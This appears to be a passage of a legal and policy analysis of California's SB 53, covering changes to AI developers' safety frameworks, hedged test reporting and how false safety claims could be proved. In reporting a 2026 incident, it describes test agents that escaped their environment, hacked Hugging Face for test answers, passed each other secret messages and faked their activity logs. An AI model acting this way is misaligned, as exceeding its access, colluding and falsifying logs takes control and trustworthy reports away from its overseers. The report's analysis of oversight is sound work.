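A developer's claim that it followed its framework is false only if the framework required something the developer did not do. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of making a false claim by promising less in the framework.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' frameworks, including xAI's. In the version dated 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI made deployment depend on a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. In the version of 30 June 2026, it wrote instead that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk, "incorporating a margin of security". Suppose xAI released a model that lied in 55% of the test's cases and announced that it had followed its framework. Anyone who ran the test could show that the announcement was false under the December text, but under the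 June text they would first have to find out what xAI's criteria were.

SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework, as long as the new version still describes the company's approach to each subject in the law. The developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval or have to list what it changed. The justification must be honest, since it is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. A developer that dropped a test to save money but claimed the test was flawed could be violating the ban.

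Frameworks were vague before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions such as pausing development, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Vague wording in a 2026 framework may therefore be an old habit rather than a response to SB 53.

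A legal minimum can also lead developers to weaken promises that exceed it. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which it described as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for a yearly review. In April, Meta changed its response to a model that reaches its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and disclosed this in its change log. Meta's new rule still forbids outside deployment unless the company has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk.

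However, developers also added commitments. Zhu counted 121 new ones in six revisions published in 2026, compared with 52 in six earlier revisions. Meta alone added 57. SB 53 and the European code both list subjects that a framework must address, so the laws may have prompted some of the additions. Not all of the additions are firm promises, because Zhu counted anything from "must" to "may" as a commitment.

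### Anthropic's two documents

On 19 December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It was the first major AI company to explain in detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers the risks of cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage; and loss of control. Anthropic said its older Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain voluntary. It also wrote that the law, by formalizing safety practices, "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later".

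Two months later, Anthropic publicly abandoned its best-known commitment. Version 2.2 of the RSP had required it to pause training a sufficiently capable model until the necessary security was in place. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promises a delay only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model.

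Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The policy introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic expects its safeguards to keep ordinary users from making biological weapons with its models, but says it "cannot make guarantees" because attackers adapt.

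This is the kind of hedging that critics of the ban feared, but SB 53 was probably not the main cause. Anthropic (2026) explained the change by arguing that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In the policy itself, it added that the least careful developers would set the pace if it paused while others went ahead. A company might not admit to a legal motive, but the old pledge had been weakening for years. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced part of its original promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk".

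The old policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They were at first unhappy that Anthropic had dropped the pledge, but came to prefer a smaller, honest promise to a large one that the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place and weakened only its promises about future ones.

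Williams and Freund report an argument that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from announcing that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. A legal penalty for breaking the pledge would discourage it further. Removing the pledge might therefore make Anthropic's test reports more candid, but it also removes a strong signal. Williams and Freund expect that a published report calling the risk unacceptable would attract much less attention than a pause, especially if Anthropic released the model anyway.

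Keeping the RSP separate from the compliance framework may also limit what California can enforce. If the compliance framework is Anthropic's only framework under the law, neither the duty to comply nor the compliance clause applies to the RSP. Anthropic says in a footnote to the RSP that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not in SB 53's sense.

However, SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, whatever the company calls them. The Attorney General could argue that the RSP fits that definition. Even if it did not, the risk clause would cover a false claim in the RSP about safeguards against biological weapons.

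OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. It says its new document is designed to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of several laws, and also uses it as its public summary under the European code. Companies with two documents can put ambitious aims in the voluntary one and limit the legal one to what they are sure of doing, but readers then have to know which promises have legal force.

A commitment can also gain legal force but lose detail. Version 2.2 of the RSP called for plans for security audits. Anthropic expected the audits to include sampling of its controls, as well as tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 has no such passage. The compliance framework as of July 2026 says that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This is firmer than an expectation, but it would be harder to prove false because almost any regular test and independent review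 would satisfy it.

Anthropic had revised its compliance framework three times by 24 July 2026. According to the changelog, it changed the risk tiers in all four risk categories in March, and in June it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic did not state in either entry whether the thresholds became stricter or looser. Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosts the framework, so readers could not compare them. SB 53 does not expressly require companies to keep old versions online, but anyone checking whether a company told the truth in April about following its framework needs the version that applied then.

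Anthropic still speaks publicly about catastrophic risk, and now promises a public Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that it uses only internally. SB 53 would have let it send its assessments of internal use to OES in confidence. Williams and Freund observe that the information appears broadly similar to what California and Europe already require, so publishing it may take Anthropic little extra work. Anthropic also campaigned for SB 53, so it is not the best test of whether the ban discourages others from speaking.

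### What developers leave out when they announce changes

*Silent Revision*, published in September 2026, measures how well developers explain changes to their frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, seven of which had been revised at least once. The study traces twelve revisions in detail, with 710 entries for individual commitments.

A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Changing "will" to "may" counted, but rewording a promise without changing its strength did not. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

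Developers gave an account of their changes for eight of the twelve revisions. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 252 (64%) were "silent" by Zhu's strict measure, meaning the developer did not identify both the change and its direction in the account. By a lenient measure, which counts only changes the developer did not mention even in general terms, 30% were silent. The difference comes from changes that developers described only vaguely. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. In one definition, it had replaced an example of AI progress doubling from its 2020–2024 rate with a reference to "historical rates".

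Across all twelve revisions, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments, and they weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 of these (75%). By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were almost equal, at 33% and 30%. The gap under the strict measure therefore arose mainly because developers more often described weakenings without making the direction clear, and it does not show that they hid bad news.

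Zhu also divided the revisions by whether the later version came out before or after SB 53 took effect.

| | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent changes, strict measure | 60% (92 of 153) | 67% (160 of 239) |
| Silent changes, lenient measure | 23% | 35% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened them | 78% (113 of 144) | 72% (117 of 162) |

The law did not visibly make developers more open about revisions. The comparison is rough because only three revisions with an account came before 2026 and five came after, mostly from different companies. The 2026 group also includes a revision by Naver, a South Korean company, and the RSP, which Anthropic does not treat as its SB 53 framework. Without those two, the strict figure for 2026 is still 66% (85 of 129), so they do not explain the result.

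The study's coding is a more serious weakness. No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first pass and the reliability checks, although Anthropic was one of the companies under study. Two other Claude models agreed closely with the final codes on which changes were material. They agreed less on whether a developer had announced a change, scoring 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were about whether an account described a change fully or only vaguely, so the lenient figure is probably more reliable than the strict one.

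The strict figure also depends on how finely one divides a framework. Zhu also counted whole sections instead of single commitments, treating a section as announced if the account fully identified any change in it. This lowered the unannounced share from 64% to 49%.

An unlisted change to a framework does not necessarily violate SB 53. The law requires a company to justify its revision, which it can do without listing every change. The ban on false or misleading statements would be relevant if the company presented an incomplete list as complete. A changelog headed "All changes in this version" could be misleading if it left out the removal of outside testing, because readers would rely on it instead of comparing two long documents. The company could reply that both versions were public, but that defence would be weak if it had taken the old one down.

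xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, including the one in June 2026, in which Zhu counted 24 weakened or removed commitments and 10 strengthened ones. If these changes amounted to a material modification of the framework, xAI owed the public a justification. Failing to publish one would break SB 53's publication rules but not the ban. Zhu does not accuse xAI of a violation, and the study was not a search for legal justifications.

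Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and its direction. The simplest way to do this would be to publish a redline, a copy of the document that marks every edit. Anthropic published one with version 3.1 of the RSP in April 2026. It marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's written summaries did not fully identify, but it did not make the direction of those two clear. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, the RSP's largest revision.

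### Test results in 2025 and 2026

Developers make promises about future tests in their frameworks and describe the results in system cards and risk reports. They were already using the main cautious phrases in these documents in 2025, so if SB 53 made them hedge more, such phrases should have become more common after January 2026.

| Kind of wording | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards as a precaution | ChatGPT agent, biological and chemical weapons (July) | GPT-5.3-Codex, cyberattacks (February) |
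| Cannot rule out a dangerous ability | Claude Opus 4, weapons (May) | GPT-5.3-Codex, cyberattacks (February) |
| "Very low" risk | Claude Opus 4, sabotage (October) | Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage (February) |
| Result of a specific test | ChatGPT agent, virology questions (July) | GPT-5.3-Codex, 12 of 15 simulated attacks (February) |

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out web tasks for users, more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI treated the model as High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it gave much the same reason for treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. The later wording alone is therefore not evidence that the law had an effect.

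Precautionary wording has a legal use that it lacked in 2025. OpenAI could use it to support the defence that the company never found that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's statements about biological weapons can be compared more closely because they come from one company and concern one risk. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic reported that the model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on "some proxy CBRN tasks", indirect tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some outside testers also found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out the danger, though it had not established that the model crossed its threshold.

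When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of the RSP in February 2026, it wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long trial in which people did real laboratory work, but those results were unclear. It added that more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

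The 2026 statement is more uncertain than the 2025 one, but it explains the uncertainty better. It specifies which kind of test has stopped being useful and why a longer one did not settle the question. That is closer to the precision that supporters of the ban hoped for than to empty hedging. But Anthropic attributes the uncertainty to its models becoming too capable for the tests, which could have happened without SB 53. The comparison is also imperfect because the later statement is about Anthropic's models in general and comes from a policy announcement.

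In a trial report on Claude Opus 4, written in summer 2025 and published that October, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by the model very low but not completely negligible. It used nearly the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. "Very low" has no number attached, so a critic would struggle to prove it false unless internal documents showed that the company's staff thought the risk was higher.

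"We cannot rule it out" is even harder to disprove, but it can still mislead. A company that ran the invented weapons test described earlier, in which three of ten novices succeeded with the model's help, could truthfully write that it cannot rule out that the model helps novices. Readers would not guess that the company already had some evidence that it does. A hedge is therefore not a complete defence under the ban, although it is much safer than a flat denial.

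A specific result is easier to check than a cautious phrase. If GPT-5.3-Codex had actually succeeded in 14 of 15 attacks, OpenAI's figure of 12 would have been false, and anyone with the test records could have shown it. Even so, developers published many such figures before and after the law took effect. These few examples come from only two companies, so they cannot show whether precise results or cautious phrases have become more common.

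### Separating the law's effect from other causes

Around the time California's law took effect, models also became more capable, so developers had less reason to write that a danger was absent. European duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, five months before SB 53 took effect. Signatories to the European code must explain in a changelog how and why they have changed their frameworks, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. When xAI replaced its MASK threshold, it used the European term "systemic risk", so European rules probably influenced the new wording more than California's law did.

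Companies may also be writing for investors. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a step towards selling shares to the public. Lawyers preparing a share sale would check safety claims carefully even if SB 53 did not exist.

A fair test needs a risk that Europe regulates and SB 53 does not. Harmful manipulation, in which a model influences people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, would work. The European code treats it as a systemic risk, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not list it as a cause. Researchers could compare the passages on biological weapons with those on manipulation in system cards that the same developers published in 2025 and 2026. People who did not know the dates could rate each passage on whether it names a test, gives the result, explains its limits and draws a conclusion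 that the result supports.

If passages about weapons gained more results and clearer limits than passages about manipulation, that would support the prediction that the ban makes developers precise. If the weapons passages gained only phrases such as "cannot rule out", that would support the prediction that it makes them hedge. The earlier documents should date from before July 2025, when the ban first appeared in the bill, because developers may have prepared for the law before it took effect.

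This comparison could still mislead. Biology tests may have become uninformative faster than manipulation tests, which would make statements about weapons more cautious for reasons unrelated to SB 53. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing only passages about similar results, such as those about models that fell equally far short of a threshold. A company's lawyers might also edit the whole card more cautiously because of SB 53, which would change both kinds of passage and hide the law's effect.

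Researchers could also compare a developer's wording before and after its revenue crosses the threshold that makes it liable to penalties. Few companies will cross it, however, and a company growing that fast is likely to hire more lawyers and safety staff anyway, which could also change the wording.

To test the fear that SB 53 discourages developers from talking about catastrophic risk, researchers would have to look beyond the documents the law requires, because a company could publish a complete system card and still stop discussing the risk elsewhere. They could count how often executives and safety staff discuss it in interviews, podcasts and blog posts, and how often they decline to answer questions about it.

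## July to October 2026: the Hugging Face attack and the limits of the ban's scope

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Without being told to, the agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

SB 53 lists a cyberattack without human oversight and the evasion of a developer's control among the possible causes of a catastrophe. But Jonathan Snow of OES told the Assembly on 10 August that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting to the state (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He acknowledged that the state knew of the attack only because OpenAI had chosen to disclose it. A month later, Pho (2026) concluded in the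 Mission Local article *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered the attack or similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

That conclusion is based on the incident-reporting rules. The ban on false statements and the duty to comply do not depend on whether an incident was reportable, so they could still apply to what a developer had said or promised about its tests.

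### Why the state did not require a report

A developer has to report only a "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds.

| Kind of critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
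| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but with no reported death or injury |
| Deception by a frontier model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Evidence of deception, but room for dispute about the increased risk |

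The first three kinds require actual harm, partly because the September 2025 amendments limited some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm", in the words of the California State Assembly's analysis that month. Under New York's bill, as it then stood, an incident was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the San Francisco Public Press. A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that had not yet hurt anyone. The Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to meet that test.

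The fourth kind of incident in California's law, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, does not require harm, and officials paid it little attention. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing, mentions only incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Mission Local reported that METR, a research nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate the attack, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like the deception the law describes.

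The definition excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could object that all this happened during an evaluation, but the company was testing whether the agents could hack, not whether they would deceive its staff.

Its better objection is that the deception did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the Assembly that three unusual conditions coincided: the agents improvised a way to communicate, one of the models was exceptionally persistent, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. The agents were also trying to get test answers rather than cause casualties. But Lindsay also said the incident showed that AI could now carry out a cyberattack from start to finish on its own.

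Whether OpenAI had anything to report is therefore less clear than Snow's answer suggests. He did not explain which part of the definition he had applied, and he spoke before METR published its findings later in August. Lindsay declined to classify the incident legally until OpenAI had finished its investigation.

### A catastrophic risk without a catastrophe

The ban does not mention critical safety incidents. Its risk clause depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which concerns what a model might do rather than what it has done.

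The attack's results fall well short of that definition. The agents' conduct fits the list of causes, but nobody has reported more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. SB 53 counts intangible property, so a court might include the value of stolen data. However, Lindsay said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agents obtained Hugging Face's customer data on a broad scale.

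Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that these thresholds left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about serious cyberattacks. An attack that cost a hospital chain $900 million and injured nobody would fall below them. So would ten separate attacks costing $200 million each, because the damage has to come from a single incident.

But an incident that does little harm can reveal a risk of much greater harm. Suppose models escape from one developer's tests ten times a year, and one escape in a thousand leads to an attack that seriously injures more than 50 people. The chance of such an attack in any year would be about 1%, even though almost every escape does little damage. A court could well consider that a material risk. After July 2026, a developer would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the risk.

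The state would have difficulty proving the second number. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that models can escape and hack a real company, but it is weak evidence of how often an escape would end in mass injury. The developer's expert could point out that the agents had a narrow goal. The state's expert could answer that agents that broke into one company for test answers might break into a hospital for the same reason and accidentally shut down something important.

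### An assurance that tests are contained

Suppose a large frontier developer writes on its blog, "Our models cannot reach the internet during testing." During a test, one of its agents then reaches the internet and breaks into another company's systems. The statement was false, but the Attorney General would still have to show that one of the ban's two clauses covers it.

The developer would argue that the risk clause does not apply because the statement was about ordinary computer security. Most escapes would lead at worst to stolen data or a few days of disruption, for which the victim could sue. The developer could add that the state had found the Hugging Face attack too minor to report. If every statement about security concerned catastrophic risk, the high thresholds in the definition would have little effect.

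The Attorney General would answer that developers isolate models during tests because they do not yet know what the models can do. If a test is meant to show whether a model can attack a power grid, isolating the model is part of how the developer manages that danger. An assurance about the isolation is then a statement about managing catastrophic risk, even if the first model to escape does something much less harmful.

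Each argument is stronger for some tests than for others. The developer should win if the model can barely write a working program, and the Attorney General should win if the developer has already said the model may be capable of a major attack. By late August, OpenAI had said that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, so a false claim about containing it would be hard to separate from catastrophic risk.

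If the developer's framework promises to run such tests without internet access, a false claim to have kept that promise falls under the compliance clause, however small the danger. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It does not require the developer to promise to isolate every test.

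The developer could still argue that the clause does not apply. A framework is by definition a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so a promise of isolation might cover only tests that pose such a risk. This argument is weak unless the framework itself contains that limit, because the compliance clause has no threshold for harm. The developer could also argue that readers would not take the blog post as a claim of compliance, because it never mentioned the framework. This argument is more serious, but the clause covers statements about "implementation" as well as compliance. If the framework promises isolation, saying that tests are isolated is a statement about implementing the framework, even if the company does not name it.

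Even if a clause applies, the good-faith exemption may protect the developer. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the Assembly that an outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, although Anthropic had told the model it had none. If a company in that position had told the public that its tests were isolated, the statement would have been false but perhaps honest. Whether it was also reasonable would depend on whether anyone had checked the evaluator's setup.

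A developer has a weaker defence if it has already seen warning signs. Snow said OpenAI had detected similar misbehaviour by its agents in the weeks before the attack. A developer that gave an unqualified assurance of containment after such a discovery would have to explain why it still believed the assurance.

Guru also said that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. The risk clause covers only catastrophic risk from a developer's "frontier models", so it probably would not cover a false assurance about that model, whatever the model could do.

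The same limits apply to what a developer says after an attack. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the Hugging Face attack. Suppose another developer announced that only ten agents had taken part in an attack of that size. If the law required the developer to report the attack to OES, leaving out most of the agents could breach that duty. In a voluntary announcement, the false number would fall under the risk clause only if it bore on catastrophic risk, for example if the developer used it to argue that its agents could not coordinate a large attack. Otherwise the state would have to rely on an older law, as it did when it sued over safety claims in November.

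### Wiener and the narrower law

In February, Wiener thought it was too soon to judge SB 53, Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* reported. By September, he thought choosing a narrower law had been a mistake. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he told Mission Local. He believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act.

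He has a good case on reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred. It is harder to know whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode made the more modest claim that the state could have started setting up mandatory audits and requiring precautions against a loss of control.

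Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in showing he had been right. He had also written SB 53 and carried it through the amendments that narrowed it. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate the problem instead.

A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, the law's yearly review is unlikely to close this gap, because it covers the definitions of the models and developers subject to the law, but not those of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. The review could address Guru's point about less powerful models, since she suggested reconsidering how much computing power makes a model a frontier model. The Legislature would have to change the thresholds for harm separately.

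### OpenAI's request in August

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

A year earlier, OpenAI had written to Newsom urging California to align its rules with federal standards. OpenAI also warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the state's environmental review law, which the company blamed for making housing harder to build. Gizmodo noted at the time that OpenAI had signalled its opposition to California's plans without naming SB 53.

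OpenAI's new request had two parts, according to a LinkedIn post by its global affairs team quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around internal security controls.

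The monitoring rule would clearly have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because it sets no minimum for injuries or damage. But it might not cover an agent that shut down a company's website without exposing confidential information. The quoted passages also do not require anyone to report what the monitoring finds.

In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a suspicion that the request would also help OpenAI against its competitors. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, said the cost of monitoring could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had similarly argued in its 2025 letter that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not. Kimura, whose company specialises in AI control systems, added that the protections might still be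 necessary. If the new duty applied only to large frontier developers, as most of SB 53 does, start-ups with little revenue would escape the cost.

OpenAI made its request very late in the Legislature's session, which ended on 31 August. California's constitution requires a bill to be in print in its final form for 72 hours before a vote, so there was about a week to write an amendment and find support for it. The Legislature does not appear to have changed SB 53 in that time. In September, OpenAI backed four other California bills, on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening against biological threats. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* does not describe any of them as an amendment to SB 53.

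Neither OpenAI's published request nor the criticisms by Wiener and Bauer-Kahan included a change to the ban on false statements. A monitoring duty could still have extended the ban indirectly. If the Legislature had added monitoring to the subjects that a framework must cover, the compliance clause would have applied to false claims about monitoring, without proof of a catastrophic risk. If it had created a duty outside the framework, a developer that falsely claimed to monitor its models might have broken only that duty, unless the claim also concerned catastrophic risk.

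## September 2026: how a false statement would come to light

California learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. A developer that has lied about its tests is unlikely to be as forthcoming. To recover a penalty, the Attorney General must show that a statement was false or misleading, and the proof could come from several sources.

| Source of proof | What it can reveal | Who sees it |
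|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, transparency reports and system cards | Contradictions between what a developer promised and what it reports doing | Anyone |
| Employees | Test results, internal warnings and who knew about them | The Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company |
| Summaries for OES | The developer's own assessment of risks from internal use | OES staff who need to know |
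| Incident reports | An event that a developer had said could not happen | OES, which may pass them on |
| Subpoenas | Test logs, emails, drafts and unredacted documents | The Attorney General |
| Outside evaluators | Findings that the developer did not produce itself | The developer, and anyone it allows the evaluators to tell |

### Public documents and redactions

Anyone can compare public documents easily and without permission. The Midas Project built its case about GPT-5.3-Codex mainly on OpenAI's framework and system card. This method suits the compliance clause because a large developer must publish both its framework and, for each new model, a summary of the steps it took to follow it. The method is much less useful for checking test results. If a company reports that its model failed a weapons test it actually passed, the other public documents will probably contain the same error.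 An outsider could try to repeat the test, but only on the released version, with its safeguards on.

The redactions that SB 53 permits make the comparison harder. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores above a certain threshold on a test about pathogens. The developer redacts the threshold, then announces that its new model scored 62% and "remained below our threshold". Nobody outside the company can check that claim, and the developer may describe the redaction only as a missing number.

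The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the developer to keep the redacted information for five years, which would let the Attorney General obtain the number later. This rule does not cover the test logs or emails behind the document. The transparency report needs only summaries of risk assessments, and a developer can leave an awkward result out of a summary without a visible redaction to alert readers.

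### Employees

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for giving information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

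An engineer who sees the company announce an outside test that never took place can report the false announcement without arguing that anyone is in danger, because a violation is enough grounds for a report.

The people who notice a false announcement may not work on safety. For example, a press officer might see an executive delete a bad result from a draft. SB 53's protections would not cover the press officer, but California already had a general law against retaliation for reporting legal violations to the authorities. SB 53 made false claims about catastrophic risk unlawful, so staff outside the safety teams can probably rely on that older law when they report one. SB 53 does not list journalists or watchdog groups among the recipients of protected reports.

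Large developers must also give safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The state may never learn of these reports, but they could still matter in court. Once an employee has told the company that a published claim is false, the company will struggle to show that repeating it was reasonable.

An employee's account is usually only the start of an investigation. A tester may know that a model passed a test for a dangerous capability on Tuesday but not that colleagues found a scoring error on Thursday.

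### What OES receives

A large developer might be more candid in its confidential summaries to OES than in public. For example, it might report that a model twice disabled its monitoring in the spring, while its chief executive says in interviews that no model has ever evaded oversight. OES would then have evidence that the executive's claim was false.

But OES may not notice or be able to act on it. SB 53 does not direct OES to compare the summaries with the company's public statements. OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the provision that lets it pass documents to others in government mentions incident reports and employees' reports, but not these summaries. And if a company tells OES the same lie it tells the public, there will be no contradiction to find.

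An incident report can disprove an earlier assurance more directly. If a developer has said that its models cannot act outside a test environment, a report that one escaped and injured someone is strong evidence against that claim. The report may be brief, since it need only give the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

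The public can also report potential incidents to OES (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), so the victim of an attack could alert the state even if the developer did not. OES must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review the public's. Most escapes will fall outside this channel because they won't meet the high thresholds for a critical safety incident.

### Subpoenas

California's Government Code lets the Attorney General subpoena documents and testimony for an investigation before filing a lawsuit. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court allowed such subpoenas if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is definite enough and the information is reasonably relevant. The Attorney General therefore does not need to prove a safety claim false before demanding the tests behind it.

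The Attorney General can subpoena almost everything the other channels miss, including the unredacted framework, the developer's copies of its summaries for OES, and the emails in which staff discussed how to word a result. California has already served subpoenas on OpenAI. But the Attorney General needs a reason to investigate, which will often come from an employee or a watchdog group, and staff who can understand the test logs. If nobody ran a test, there are no results to subpoena, and the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proving the exemption.

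### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims before anyone suspects a lie, but they depend on the developer for access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the limits on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

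The investigators still found that the agents had faked some of their activity logs, so even narrow access can produce findings that a company would rather not publish. An evaluator who found that the company had lied might find it harder to speak out, because evaluators often sign confidentiality agreements and SB 53's whistleblower rules do not protect contractors.

### The audit laws of 9 September

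On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state could not expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework". Neither law requires any developer to hire an auditor, now or later, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could be read to mean that they do.

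SB 813 expressly does not require an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer may pay such an organisation at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. Each organisation will report yearly to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but does not have to tell them what it found at any particular company.

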